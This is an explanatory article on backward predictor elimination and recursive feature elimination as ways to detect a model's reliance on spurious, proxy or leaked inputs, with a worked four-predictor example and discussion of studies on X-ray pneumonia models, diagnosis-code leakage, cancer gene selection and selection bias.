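# Backward predictor elimination as a test for reliance on spurious features

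## Spurious predictors, proxies and correlated inputs

Backward predictor elimination is one way to investigate which inputs a predictive model needs and whether it should need them. The analyst starts with a model that uses every input, removes the least useful one, retrains, and repeats, recording how accuracy changes after each removal. The procedure began as a way of choosing small sets of inputs, but auditors can also use it to look for inputs that predict well only because of how the data were collected, such as the type of scanner in a model that is supposed to recognise chest disease.

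Accuracy helps show whether a model needs an input, which can mean either that the trained model uses it or that a model retrained without it would be less accurate. Whether the model should rely on the input depends on where people will use the model, which the data table doesn't record.

### Basic terms

A predictor is one input variable of a model; most machine-learning papers call it a feature. In a table of hospital records with one row per patient, age and the presence of a cough are both predictors. The label is what the model has to predict, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. Training means adjusting the model until its predictions fit the known labels of a set of cases well. For example, training on 1,000 past patients might determine how much weight the model gives to a cough. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the prediction matches the label, so a model that diagnoses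 90 out of 100 patients correctly has an accuracy of 90%.

Accuracy can be misleading when the classes differ greatly in size. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used data on 422,534 hospital admissions, of which 2.0% ended in death. A model that predicted survival for every patient would be 98% accurate but useless. Medical papers therefore often report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

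k-fold cross-validation splits the cases at random into k groups of equal size, called folds: 1,000 patients and k = 10 give ten folds of 100. The analyst trains the model k times, each time on all the folds but one, and scores it on the fold left out, so that every patient serves once as a test for a model trained without that patient. The average of the scores is the cross-validated accuracy, and Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved for ordinary linear regression that such an average estimates how well models trained on other samples from the same population would do.

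*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) uses "correlation" in the broad sense of any observed relationship between two variables. In the narrow sense, correlation is a specific measure of how strong that relationship is, such as Pearson's coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. For two yes/no variables that are each "yes" half the time, the coefficient is twice the share of cases in which they match, minus one. If a cough and a diagnosis are two such variables and match in 80% of cases, their correlation is 0.6. A coin toss would match the diagnosis in 50% of cases, so its correlation with the diagnosis is 0.

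Analysts rank predictors by computing an importance score for each one. Ramadan and colleagues trained three kinds of model to predict death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone. For their logistic regression, they scored each code by its odds ratio, the factor by which the code multiplies the odds of death in the model. The odds ratio was about 220 for cardiac arrest and 98 for an encounter for palliative care. Palliative care ranked first in their random forest, which averages many decision trees. It ranked fourth in XGBoost, another tree-based method, where a do-not-resuscitate code ranked first. A predictor's rank therefore depends on the model and the scoring rule as much as on the data.

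A proxy is a predictor that carries much of the same information as another variable and can stand in for it, as a postcode can for income. Proxies can be hard to recognise. In the XGBoost model, the 17th most important code was a superficial injury to the cornea, which is rarely fatal. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that clinicians take the time to record such minor problems when a patient is stable, in which case the code is a proxy for stability.

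### What makes a predictor spurious

In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious if neither causes the other and it arises by chance or because a third variable drives both. For example, the brightness of the night and the range of the tides correlate because both depend on the moon. Bell and Wang point out that this correlation is spurious in the statistical sense but still useful, since a model might predict tides from brightness reasonably well.

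Machine-learning researchers rarely use "spurious" in its causal sense. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on spurious correlations and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it fails to carry over to new data. Other reasons were that it is irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it could do harm (80) and that a human would not use it (53). Many papers gave more than one reason.

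For an audit, a suitable definition of a spurious predictor is one that is associated with the label in the available data for a reason that will not hold where the model is used. The textbook example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Photographs usually show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a model trained on them can do well by relying on the background, but it can then misclassify a cow on a beach.

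On this definition, the same column can be spurious for one use of the data and sound for another. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of water, which is spurious for recognising an otter but not for recognising a lakeshore. For that study, people inspected 5,000 pairings of a class with a visual feature in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and judged 630 of them spurious. Their judgements depended on what each class means, which a correlation coefficient does not measure. Bell and Wang write more generally that what makes a correlation spurious "is rarely a property of the data itself".

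They also complain that researchers rarely specify the new settings to which a correlation should carry over. Any correlation will break in some imaginable setting, so requiring predictors to hold "in general" would rule them all out. Researchers need to specify where a model will be used before they can call any of its inputs spurious.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Because the rates differed so much, a rule that used only the hospital an image came from reached an AUC of 0.861 on pooled images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. A neural network trained on the pooled images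 reached 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

To check that the difference in rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on Indiana's. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the network scored 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana's. The gain at the original hospitals is well established, but the loss at Indiana is less certain because the Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and the two confidence intervals overlap. Still, the network scored higher on images from the hospitals it was trained on, the test that most developers run, when the hospital was a stronger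 predictor of pneumonia. The hospital of origin is a spurious predictor for a model meant for Indiana, but the correlation would still hold for a model used only on the same mixture of images from the original two hospitals.

The same study shows that a spurious predictor can have many proxies. Radiographers place a small metal token in the corner of the image, and its look differs between hospitals, so the network could use it to identify the source. But masking the token would not have hidden the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

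### Genuine, spurious and leaked predictors

A genuine predictor has a relation to the label that will still hold in use, and its value is available when the model has to predict. Fever is a fair example for pneumonia. Spurious predictors fail the first condition. Leaked predictors fail differently, because they were recorded after the outcome or derived from it.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, cite a study that predicted high blood pressure from, among other things, whether the patient took drugs for it. The model would not have that information for a new patient, and there is nothing left to predict for a patient already on the drugs. Ramadan and colleagues describe a larger-scale case involving diagnosis codes, which hospitals finalise after discharge and which include brain death. Models trained only on these codes predicted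 death during the same stay with AUCs of 0.971 to 0.976, better than published models that had access to much more of the record. The database's documentation warns against using the codes this way, but 37 of 92 published models that predicted an outcome within the same admission from this database or its predecessor used them.

Usage varies. Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage as a spurious relationship that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data, which would make leaked predictors a subclass of spurious ones. For an audit, it is better to distinguish the two because different checks expose them. Testing the model at another hospital tends to expose a spurious predictor but may miss a leaked one, since a code for brain death presumably accompanies death in every hospital's records. Checking when the value was entered exposes the leak.

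Some inputs don't fit neatly into one category. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a tube in the X-ray shows that the diagnosis has already been made, and a model that relies on tubes will miss the untreated patients who most need the diagnosis. Similarly, most of the X-rays at Mount Sinai came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to use portable scanning as a sign of pneumonia. They add that models relying on such common medical practices may even generalize well to other hospitals yet have little clinical use. Whether to call such an input spurious therefore depends, again, on what the model is for.

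Accuracy alone cannot sort inputs into these classes, because inputs of every class can raise it. In cross-validation, the test cases come from the same collection as the training cases, with the same scanners and the same codes entered late. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a trade-off which implies that learning a spurious correlation can improve performance on data from the same distribution. Zheng, Ye and Zhang state in *ShortcutProbe* that it is hard to tell from high performance whether a model is robust or "right for the wrong reasons". Very high accuracy can be a reason to look for leakage, but it does not identify the column responsible. Kapoor and Narayanan choose not to subdivide illegitimate predictors, because the judgement requires knowledge of the particular field.

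### The four-predictor example

A small artificial example allows exact numbers. A classifier has four yes/no predictors and must decide whether a patient has a chest disease. Half of the patients have it.

| Predictor | Meaning | Matches the diagnosis | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first clinical sign | 80% | 0.60 |
| B | second clinical sign | 80% | 0.60 |
| S | portable scanner used | 90% | 0.80 |
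| P | ward code | 86% | 0.72 |

A and B are genuine predictors. S matches the diagnosis so well because staff scanned the sicker patients in bed. It is spurious for any clinic that chooses its scanners on other grounds, such as one that uses the portable machine for everybody. P is a proxy for S: the two agree in 95% of cases, a correlation of 0.90. P is right when S is right and P agrees with it, or when S is wrong and P disagrees with it, so P's accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86. Ward codes of this sort are plausible. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* raises the possibility that an X-ray machine kept in a dedicated COVID-19 ward leaves a signature in its images that a model can use to infer the diagnosis.

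A, B and S are independent given the diagnosis, so among patients with the disease, and among those without it, whether one of them is right has no bearing on whether the others are. Each matches the diagnosis at the same rate in both groups. The predictors still correlate across all patients because each follows the diagnosis (A and S match in 74% of cases). Real signs would be less independent, since a very sick patient is likely to show both and to be scanned in bed. P depends on S alone, so once S is known, P adds no information about the diagnosis.

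The best possible classifier for these four inputs is a plain majority vote of A, B and S. This follows from a result by Nitzan and Paroush (1982), which *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) sets out. If the classes are balanced and the voters err independently, the rule with the fewest errors is a weighted vote in which a voter that is right with probability p gets the weight ln(p / (1 − p)). A and B each get ln 4, about 1.39, and S gets ln 9, about 2.20. P gets no vote because it is only a noisy copy of S. A and B together weigh 2.77, which is more than S, and S together with either A or B outweighs the other, so any two outvote the third.

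Its accuracy follows from listing the ways in which the votes can fall.

| Votes | Share of all cases | Share of all cases in which the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and S all agree | 58.0% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 57.6% |
| A and B agree, S differs | 10.0% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 6.4% |
| A and B differ, S decides | 32.0% | 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 28.8% |
| Total | 100% | 92.8% |

The majority vote is least reliable when both signs contradict the scanner. The signs are then right in 64% of cases, so following them is still better than following the scanner. Overall, the majority vote is right in 92.8% of cases, and no classifier with access to A, B, S and P can do better on this population.

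## How backward elimination works, step by step

The versions of backward elimination differ mainly in how they choose the next predictor to remove. Sequential backward selection tries removing each remaining predictor in turn, then drops the one whose removal lowers accuracy the least. Recursive feature elimination (RFE) trains a single model at each step and removes the predictor with the lowest importance score, which takes much less computation. On the four-predictor example, the two methods happen to remove the predictors in the same order.

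### Sequential backward selection

1. Train the model on all the predictors and record its cross-validated accuracy.
2. Leave out one predictor, retrain the model on the rest and record the cross-validated accuracy. Put the predictor back and do the same for each of the others.
3. Remove for good the predictor whose absence left the accuracy highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining predictors until there is only one, or until every further removal would cost more accuracy than the analyst is willing to lose.

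The elimination curve plots accuracy against the number of predictors left. The predictors that remain when the analyst stops are the surviving set. In Python, scikit-learn's *SequentialFeatureSelector* runs this procedure if the analyst sets its direction to backward, and it uses five-fold cross-validation by default.

The four-predictor example is small enough to work out every trial removal by hand. The accuracies below are for the best possible classifier on each set of predictors. Cross-validated accuracy would approach these values with a very large number of patients.

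| Predictors in the model | Accuracy | Without A | Without B | Without S | Without P | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, S, P | 92.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.8% | P |
| A, B, S | 92.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% | – | A (tied with B) |
| B, S | 90.0% | – | 90.0% | 80.0% | – | B |
| S | 90.0% | – | – | – | – | – |

Removing P doesn't change the accuracy because the majority vote never used it. Removing S at this point would lower accuracy by 1.3 points. The prediction would then depend on P when A and B disagree, so the accuracy would be 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.86, or 91.5%. Removing A or B would lower accuracy by 2.8 points, because a single clinical sign is too weak to outweigh the scanner.

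Once P is gone, no other predictor can replace S. Removing S would lower accuracy to 80.0%, because the model would have to guess whenever A and B disagreed. Removing either A or B gives 90.0%, so the procedure removes one of them. Suppose it removes A. The best classifier then follows S whenever S and B differ, so B has no effect on any prediction. Accuracy therefore stays at 90.0% when B is removed and only S remains.

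Backward elimination removes the proxy, P, first and keeps the spurious predictor, S, longest. An analyst who accepts no loss of accuracy stops with A, B and S, while one who accepts a loss of three points stops with S alone. P is removed first because S can replace it, so its early removal isn't evidence that the ward code is unrelated to the scanner.

### Recursive feature elimination

Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002), in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines*, introduced RFE as a way to find small sets of genes for diagnosing cancer. It replaces the trial removals with a score:

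1. Train the model on the remaining predictors.
2. Compute an importance score for each of them from the trained model.
3. Remove the predictor with the lowest score.
4. Go back to step 1, and continue until no predictors are left.

Reversing the order of removal gives a ranking of the predictors. To draw an elimination curve, the analyst must also measure cross-validated accuracy at each subset size.

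Guyon and colleagues used a linear support vector machine (SVM). A linear classifier multiplies each predictor by a weight, adds the results and assigns the class based on whether the total is positive or negative. An SVM sets the weights to make the gap between the two classes as wide as possible, so the borderline cases determine the weights. Guyon and colleagues used the square of each predictor's weight as its importance score.

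The reason for the square lies in how training works. Training searches for the weights that make some objective J, such as the total squared error, as small as possible. Removing predictor i amounts to setting its weight wᵢ to zero, so a sensible score is the amount by which J would then change. At the minimum, the slope of J is zero, and the first term that matters in a Taylor expansion is the one with the second derivative:

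change in J ≈ ½ × (∂²J/∂wᵢ²) × wᵢ²

For a linear SVM, J is half the sum of the squared weights, so the second derivative is 1 and the change is ½wᵢ². Ranking by this change is the same as ranking by wᵢ². The approximation comes from Optimal Brain Damage, a method for pruning neural networks that LeCun, Denker and Solla published in 1990.

Squared weights are comparable only if the predictors are on the same scale. Recording patients' heights in millimetres instead of metres would divide that predictor's weight by 1,000 and its squared weight by a million without changing the information. Guyon and colleagues therefore subtracted each gene's mean and divided by its standard deviation before training.

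The formula also holds all the other weights fixed, whereas sequential backward selection lets the model adjust to each removal. In the four-predictor example, with "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as −1, a logistic regression trained on unlimited data would arrive at the voting weights from the previous section, which are 1.39 each for A and B, 2.20 for S and 0 for P. The squares are 1.92, 1.92, 4.83 and 0, so RFE would remove P first, then A and B, and keep S until last. In the trial removals, however, removing S hurt performance less than removing A or B as long as P was there to replace it.

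Guyon and colleagues retrain after every removal because a score that estimates the effect of removing one predictor does not reliably estimate the effect of removing several. Their example has five predictors, two copies of x₁ and three copies of x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are equally useful. If the classifier spreads its weight evenly over identical copies, each x₁ gets 1/4 and each x₂ gets 1/6. Keeping the two highest-scoring predictors from this first model would keep both copies of x₁ and lose x₂. RFE instead removes one copy of x₂ and retrains, which gives the two remaining copies 1/4 each. It keeps removing surplus copies until one x₁ and one x₂ are left with 1/2 each. In their experiments on colon tissue, RFE also did better than a single fixed ranking, particularly for small sets of genes.

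### The cost of each method

With 100 predictors, sequential backward selection tries 100 removals at the first step, 99 at the second and so on down to 2, for a total of 5,049. Five-fold cross-validation trains five models for each removal, or 25,245 in total, plus five for the full set of predictors. RFE trains one model at each size from 100 down to 1, so running it once in each of the five folds trains 500 models, about a fiftieth as many. Doubling the number of predictors doubles the number of models RFE trains but roughly quadruples the number for sequential backward selection.

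In *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, Kohavi and John (1997) calculated that reducing a DNA data set from 180 predictors to 12, one at a time, would mean scoring 30,240 sets, with five models for each. (Their search also considers putting predictors back; without that option, the number is 16,212.) With a shortcut, they scored only 3,555 sets, which still took about 46 hours of computing time. For the 7,129 genes in the leukaemia data that Guyon and colleagues used, sequential backward selection with five folds would need about 127 million model fits. Their RFE program ranked the genes in three hours on a Pentium processor.

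### Removing predictors in batches

When even RFE is too slow, analysts remove several predictors at each step. *VSURF*, a paper on a software package for variable selection, describes a widely used method by Díaz-Uriarte and Alvarez de Andrés (2006) that discards the least important 20% at each step and trains a new random forest on the rest. Smaller batches take longer, which matters for large datasets. Darst, Malecki and Engelman worked with 202,919 genotypes in *Using recursive feature elimination in random forest to account for correlated variables*. Reducing these to about 200 takes 31 steps when removing 20% at a time, 227 when removing 3%, and more than 202,000 when removing one genotype at a time.

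Removing predictors in batches is risky because some may be dispensable individually but not together. Kohavi and John describe two yes/no predictors that are always opposites, so each carries the same information. A model that relies on this information can lose either predictor without harm, but if it loses both, its predictions are no better than chance.

The same thing can happen in the four-predictor example. In the first round of trial removals, performance drops least when P or S is removed. An analyst who removed two predictors at a time would discard both and be left with A and B at 80.0%, although S with either sign gives 90.0%.

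One safeguard is to test the batch as a whole. A method proposed by Shigeo Abe of Kobe University lists the predictors that can each be removed without lowering cross-validation accuracy, then tries deleting them all together. If the accuracy holds, the search ends. If it falls, the method deletes only the predictor whose removal improves accuracy most and makes a shorter list. The shortcut that Kohavi and John used on the DNA data starts with a small batch instead. It combines the two most promising changes, then the three most promising, and continues for as long as the estimated accuracy improves.

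Guyon and colleagues got better results by removing genes one at a time than in chunks, but the difference was significant only once fewer than 100 genes were left. They suggest removing genes in chunks at first and switching to one at a time when a few hundred remain. This seems a reasonable compromise, though their evidence comes from two small data sets.

### From stepwise regression to wrappers

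Backward elimination is older than modern machine learning. Statisticians used it in stepwise regression, for which Efroymson published a popular algorithm in 1960. The backward form repeatedly deletes the variable whose loss worsens the fit least, and stops when any further deletion would worsen it by a statistically significant amount. It usually measures the fit on the same data used to build the model, without separate test cases.

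Kohavi and John credit Marill and Green with introducing sequential backward selection. In *On the effectiveness of receptors in recognition systems* (1963), Marill and Green studied machines that classify an object, such as a hand-printed character, by running a battery of tests on it. Engineers at the time compared batteries by counting correct recognitions. Marill and Green wanted a formal measure to replace this count, and they asked how a battery's value depends on the correlations among its tests. Later textbooks kept using formal measures. The version in O'Reilly's *Suboptimal Searching Techniques* scores each set of predictors by class separability, which is how well the predictors keep the classes apart.

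Kohavi and John went back to counting correct predictions. Their method, which they call a wrapper, treats the learning algorithm as a black box and scores each set of predictors by the accuracy of the resulting model. They estimated accuracy by five-fold cross-validation, which they repeated up to five times when the estimate was too noisy. They then subtracted 0.1 points for every predictor so that the smaller of two equally accurate sets would score higher.

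Their argument for wrappers is that the best set of predictors depends on the learning algorithm. In one of their artificial data sets, four predictors determine the label exactly, and a fifth, which is not part of the rule, matches the label 75% of the time. With a decision tree, their search removed the fifth predictor and reached 100% accuracy. With naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the predictors as independent given the label, the search kept it. Naive Bayes cannot represent the true rule, and its accuracy was 90.6% with the fifth predictor and 87.5% without it.

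They also compared backward elimination with forward selection, which starts with no predictors and adds them. Forward selection takes less computation because most of its models are small, but it can miss predictors that are useful only in combination. In another artificial data set, the label is "yes" if at least three of seven predictors are "yes". The first few additions did not improve a decision tree's accuracy, so forward selection ended with no predictors and an accuracy of 77.3%, the share of the larger class. Backward elimination kept all seven and reached 100%. On the DNA data, however, backward elimination stopped too early, with 36 predictors and an accuracy of 91.2%, while forward selection chose 11 predictors and reached 94.3%.

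### Results on cancer genes

Guyon and colleagues tested RFE on two datasets of gene activity in tissue samples. The leukaemia data covered 72 patients with one of two types of the disease. The colon data covered 62 samples, 40 cancerous and 22 normal, with 2,000 genes measured in each. They compared RFE with a baseline from a 1999 study by Golub and colleagues, which scores each gene separately by the difference between its average activity in the two classes, relative to its spread within them.

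They measured error mainly by leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one case at a time. On the leukaemia data, RFE found two genes that gave no leave-one-out errors, whereas the baseline needed 64 genes to reach one error. On the colon data, RFE was 98% accurate with four genes, compared with 86% for the baseline.

These error rates are too low, because the genes were selected using all the samples, including each one later used as a test. For the leukaemia data, Guyon and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by selecting genes on 38 patients and testing the classifiers on the other 34. An SVM with all 7,129 genes made five errors, the best set from the baseline method made one, and RFE's sets of 8 and 16 genes made none. The difference between one error and none is small, and these were the set sizes that did best on the test patients. Still, the result supports the claim that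 RFE can discard most of the genes without losing accuracy.

Guyon and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. The top genes in the baseline ranking all carry much the same information, because that method never checks whether a gene adds anything to the others. RFE tends to keep one of several similar genes and use the remaining places for genes that complement it. Similarly, in the four-predictor example, P matches the diagnosis more often than A or B does, so a ranking of single predictors would put it second, but backward elimination removes it first.

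For the same reason, Guyon and colleagues warn that the last predictors remaining "are not necessarily the ones that are individually most relevant". The remaining predictors are useful as a group. Guyon and colleagues found that a slight change in the starting set of genes often led to a completely different order of removal.

Both RFE and sequential backward selection are also greedy: they never restore a predictor after removing it. Each set they find is therefore a subset of the one before, even though the best pair of predictors may not include the best single predictor. Searching all combinations avoids this restriction but can overfit the training data. When Guyon and colleagues tried it on a set of genes that RFE had already narrowed down, they easily found a pair with no leave-one-out errors on the training patients, but the pair misclassified 13 of the 34 test patients. They concluded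 that greedy search protects against overfitting, though they could not explain how.

The colon data also contained something close to a spurious predictor. The tumour samples were mostly epithelial cells, which line the colon, while the normal samples included a lot of smooth muscle, so a classifier could separate the two groups by muscle content without using any gene related to cancer. When Guyon and colleagues trained on only 31 samples, a smooth-muscle gene came first in both the RFE ranking and the baseline ranking.

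With all 62 samples, the ranking of smooth-muscle genes depended on the classifier used in RFE. The highest-ranking one came 41st with an SVM, 4th with linear discriminant analysis and 1st with a classifier that minimises squared error, meaning it was the last gene left. Guyon and colleagues think the SVM did better because it relies on borderline cases, which in this data set included tumours with a lot of muscle and normal samples with little. They add that relying so heavily on a few unusual samples makes the method sensitive to errors in the data. They recognised the muscle genes by reading their descriptions. All three versions of RFE reached 100% leave-one-out accuracy with some number of genes.

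## Cross-validated accuracy as the guide

Backward elimination needs a stopping rule, or it would remove every predictor. Under most rules, the analyst uses the elimination curve to choose a number of predictors at which cross-validated accuracy is at or near its highest. But if the analyst also used the test cases to choose the predictors, even random noise can appear to predict perfectly. And if the training and test cases share the same accidental association, a spurious predictor will look useful however carefully the analyst measures accuracy.

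### Stopping rules

The simplest rule is to choose the size with the highest accuracy. The RFECV class in scikit-learn, which combines RFE with cross-validation, runs a separate elimination on the training part of each fold, adds up the scores at each size and picks the size with the highest total, or the smaller size if two tie. It then repeats the elimination on all the data to select the predictors. In the four-predictor example, the sets of four and three predictors tie at 92.8%, so this rule would keep A, B and S.

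Other rules give up some accuracy for a smaller set. The help page for *pickSizeBest*, a function in the R package caret, also describes a tolerance rule, which picks the smallest set whose performance is within a chosen percentage of the best. An early version of caret set the tolerance to 1.5% by default. In the example, that would require an accuracy of at least 91.4%, so the rule would again keep A, B and S.

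A tolerance of three percentage points would keep only S. At a clinic that uses the portable scanner for everyone, that model would give every patient the same diagnosis. Small changes in the rule can also change the outcome. The caret package measures the loss as a percentage of the best accuracy, and the 2.8 points lost by keeping only S are 3.02% of 92.8. A setting of 3 would therefore keep all three predictors, while 3.1 would keep only S.

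### Selection bias

Suppose a study has ten patients and measures 2,000 yes/no genes, none related to the disease. Each gene has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the diagnosis in all ten patients, so about two genes will match perfectly by luck. If the analyst uses all ten patients to pick one of these genes and then cross-validates a model based on it, the model will score 100%, because the gene also matches in every test fold. On new patients, the model would be right half the time. This error is called selection bias.

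To avoid it, the analyst has to repeat the selection inside the cross-validation, without using the test cases. Nested cross-validation does this with two layers of folds:

1. Divide the cases into outer folds, for example ten, and set one aside.
2. Divide the remaining cases into inner folds. For each inner fold, run the elimination on the other inner folds and score every size on the one left out.
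3. Average the inner scores and use the stopping rule to choose a size.
4. Run the elimination again on all the cases outside the outer test fold, down to the chosen size, and train a model on the surviving predictors.
5. Score this model on the outer fold set aside in step 1.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 for each of the other outer folds and average the scores.

The average estimates the accuracy of the whole procedure, including the selection. To get a model for use, the analyst runs steps 2 to 4 on all the cases. With 100 predictors, ten outer folds and five inner ones, the estimate requires up to 6,000 model fits, compared with 500 for running RFE once in each of five folds.

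Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured how much selection bias affects RFE. They used a linear SVM on the same colon and leukaemia data as Guyon and colleagues. They randomly split the 62 colon samples into two halves, each with 20 tumours and 11 normal samples, then selected genes on one half and tested the model on the other. Over 50 such splits, the average test error was lowest with 26 genes, at 17.5%. Guyon and colleagues had reported an error of 2% with four genes, uncorrected for selection bias.

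The bias was only about 5 points for the leukaemia data, where the classes are easier to separate. When Ambroise and McLachlan trained on all available samples, they estimated the bias at 10 to 15 points for the colon data and 2 to 3 points for the leukaemia data. Ten-fold cross-validation that repeated the gene selection in every fold came close to the true test error in both cases.

The corrected curves support part of what Guyon and colleagues claimed. The error stayed roughly constant as RFE removed genes, until about 64 were left, and then rose sharply. Most of the genes were therefore dispensable, but a handful was not enough to keep the error low.

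Ambroise and McLachlan also shuffled the labels of the colon samples, so that genes could match them only by luck, and ran RFE on 20 of these shuffled datasets. The uncorrected leave-one-out error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. The corrected estimates were between 40% and 45%, roughly what guessing would give. Analysts can check their own procedure the same way, since accuracy should fall to chance when they shuffle the labels and repeat every step.

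Furlanello, Serafini and colleagues (2003), in *Entropy-based gene ranking without selection bias*, found the same problem. On an artificial dataset of pure noise, RFE needed only 20 predictors for a perfect score on the cases it had used for the ranking. On the colon data, they reached zero error with eight genes using the real labels and with 14 using random labels. They then randomly split the data into training and test samples 50 times and ran three-fold cross-validation within each training set. They chose the number of genes at which a curve fitted to the cross-validation errors levelled off. The test error on the colon data was 15.9% with 80 genes, close to what Ambroise and McLachlan had found.

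Selection bias is smaller when there are many cases and few predictors. *Pitfalls of supervised feature selection* (Smialowski, Frishman and Kramer, 2010) used the frequencies of the 20 amino acids in a protein to predict randomly assigned labels. Selecting predictors on all the data raised the AUC by about 0.5 in the smallest datasets, the difference between guessing and a perfect ranking, but by only 0.04 with 1,000 proteins. Selection bias is therefore a much smaller risk in an audit of a table with a few dozen columns and many thousands of rows than in a gene study, although nested cross-validation is still safer.

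### Differences smaller than the noise

Each point on an elimination curve is an accuracy estimate from a limited number of cases. Suppose the four-predictor data cover 500 patients and the analyst wants to know how much accuracy would drop if P replaced S. In the whole population, the drop is 1.28 percentage points. Each model's estimated accuracy has a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) of about 1.2 percentage points. If the analyst tested the models on two separate groups of 500 patients, the standard error of the difference would be 1.7 percentage points, which is larger than the difference itself.

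A paired comparison tests both models on the same patients and counts how often each is right when they disagree. The models disagree only when A and B differ (32% of cases) and S and P also differ (5%), which happens in 1.6% of cases, or about 8 of the 500 patients. S is right in 90% of these cases, so the model with S is typically right on seven of the eight. Pairing lowers the standard error of the difference to 0.56 points. But even if the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur 7% of the time, so 500 patients are barely enough to distinguish S from its proxy.

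Repeating the cross-validation with new random folds and averaging also reduces noise, but only the noise from how patients were assigned to folds. It cannot make up for having only 500 patients. An analyst who averages many repeats may get a smooth curve and overestimate how precise it is.

Noise is a bigger problem when the analyst compares many predictor sets, because the highest score is probably due in part to chance. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) argues that low variance in a selection criterion matters at least as much as lack of bias, because selection can overfit a noisy criterion.

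The one-standard-error rule allows for some of this noise by choosing the smallest set of predictors whose accuracy is within one standard error of the best. *A comprehensive comparison of random forests and support vector machines* describes a similar choice in backward elimination with random forests, where the analyst can keep either the set of genes with the lowest error or the smallest set whose error is statistically indistinguishable from the lowest.

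If the measured accuracies in the four-predictor example matched the true ones, 500 patients would give a cut-off of about 91.6%, and the one-standard-error rule would keep A, B and S. With 80 patients, the standard error would be 2.9 points and the rule would keep S alone, because there would be too little evidence that A and B help. Dropping them is reasonable for someone who wants a compact model, but an auditor could mistake their removal for evidence that the clinical signs are useless.

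A single point on the curve can also average over different sets of predictors. In the four-predictor example, A and B are equally useful, so at size two, chance determines which of them survives with S in each fold. The guide to caret's *Recursive Feature Elimination* suggests combining the lists from different resamples into a consensus ranking. Furlanello and colleagues counted how often each gene was selected in 50 runs and labelled those selected more than 25 times. These counts can understate the importance of interchangeable predictors. A and B would each appear in about half of the two-predictor sets, even though every set would contain one of them.

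scikit-learn's *Recursive feature elimination with cross-validation* illustrates the effect of correlated predictors on the curve. It generates 500 cases with 15 predictors: three informative ones, two that are combinations of those three, and ten that are random noise. RFE with logistic regression and five folds selects three predictors. Accuracy is about the same with three to five predictors and declines when the model includes more, because the noise predictors cause overfitting.

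The introduction to scikit-learn's example warns that the correlated predictors make the selection vary between folds. However, a newer version of the example prints the selection for each fold, and the same three predictors were selected in all five. This agreement is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because any two of the training sets share three quarters of their cases. It also doesn't prove that the three are the original informative predictors, since a linear model can often use a combination of predictors in place of one of them.

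### Changes in confidence

Accuracy depends only on whether each prediction is right. If a predictor changes how confident the model is but never changes its diagnosis, removing it will not affect accuracy.

Suppose the only predictors left in the example are A and S. Accuracy is 90.0% with or without A, but A changes the predicted probabilities. For a patient scanned with the portable scanner, the model with S alone predicts a 90% probability of disease. Adding A changes this to 97% if the sign is present and 69% if it is absent. A doctor might well treat a patient at 97% differently from one at 69%.

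Log-loss measures this. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A model that is certain and always right has a log-loss of 0, and one that always gives 50% has a log-loss of 0.693. For S alone, the log-loss is:

−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.325

With both predictors, there are four possible outcomes:

| S | A | Share of cases | Probability given to the correct diagnosis |
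|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 72% | 97.3% |
| right | wrong | 18% | 69.2% |
| wrong | right | 8% | 30.8% |
| wrong | wrong | 2% | 2.7% |

Averaging −ln(p) over these outcomes gives 0.252. Dropping A therefore raises the log-loss by 29%, although accuracy stays the same. The AUC also falls, from 0.954 to 0.900.

The difference is visible along the whole elimination curve:

| Predictors left | Accuracy | Log-loss |
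|---|---|---|
| A, B, S | 92.8% | 0.193 |
| B, S | 90.0% | 0.252 |
| S | 90.0% | 0.325 |

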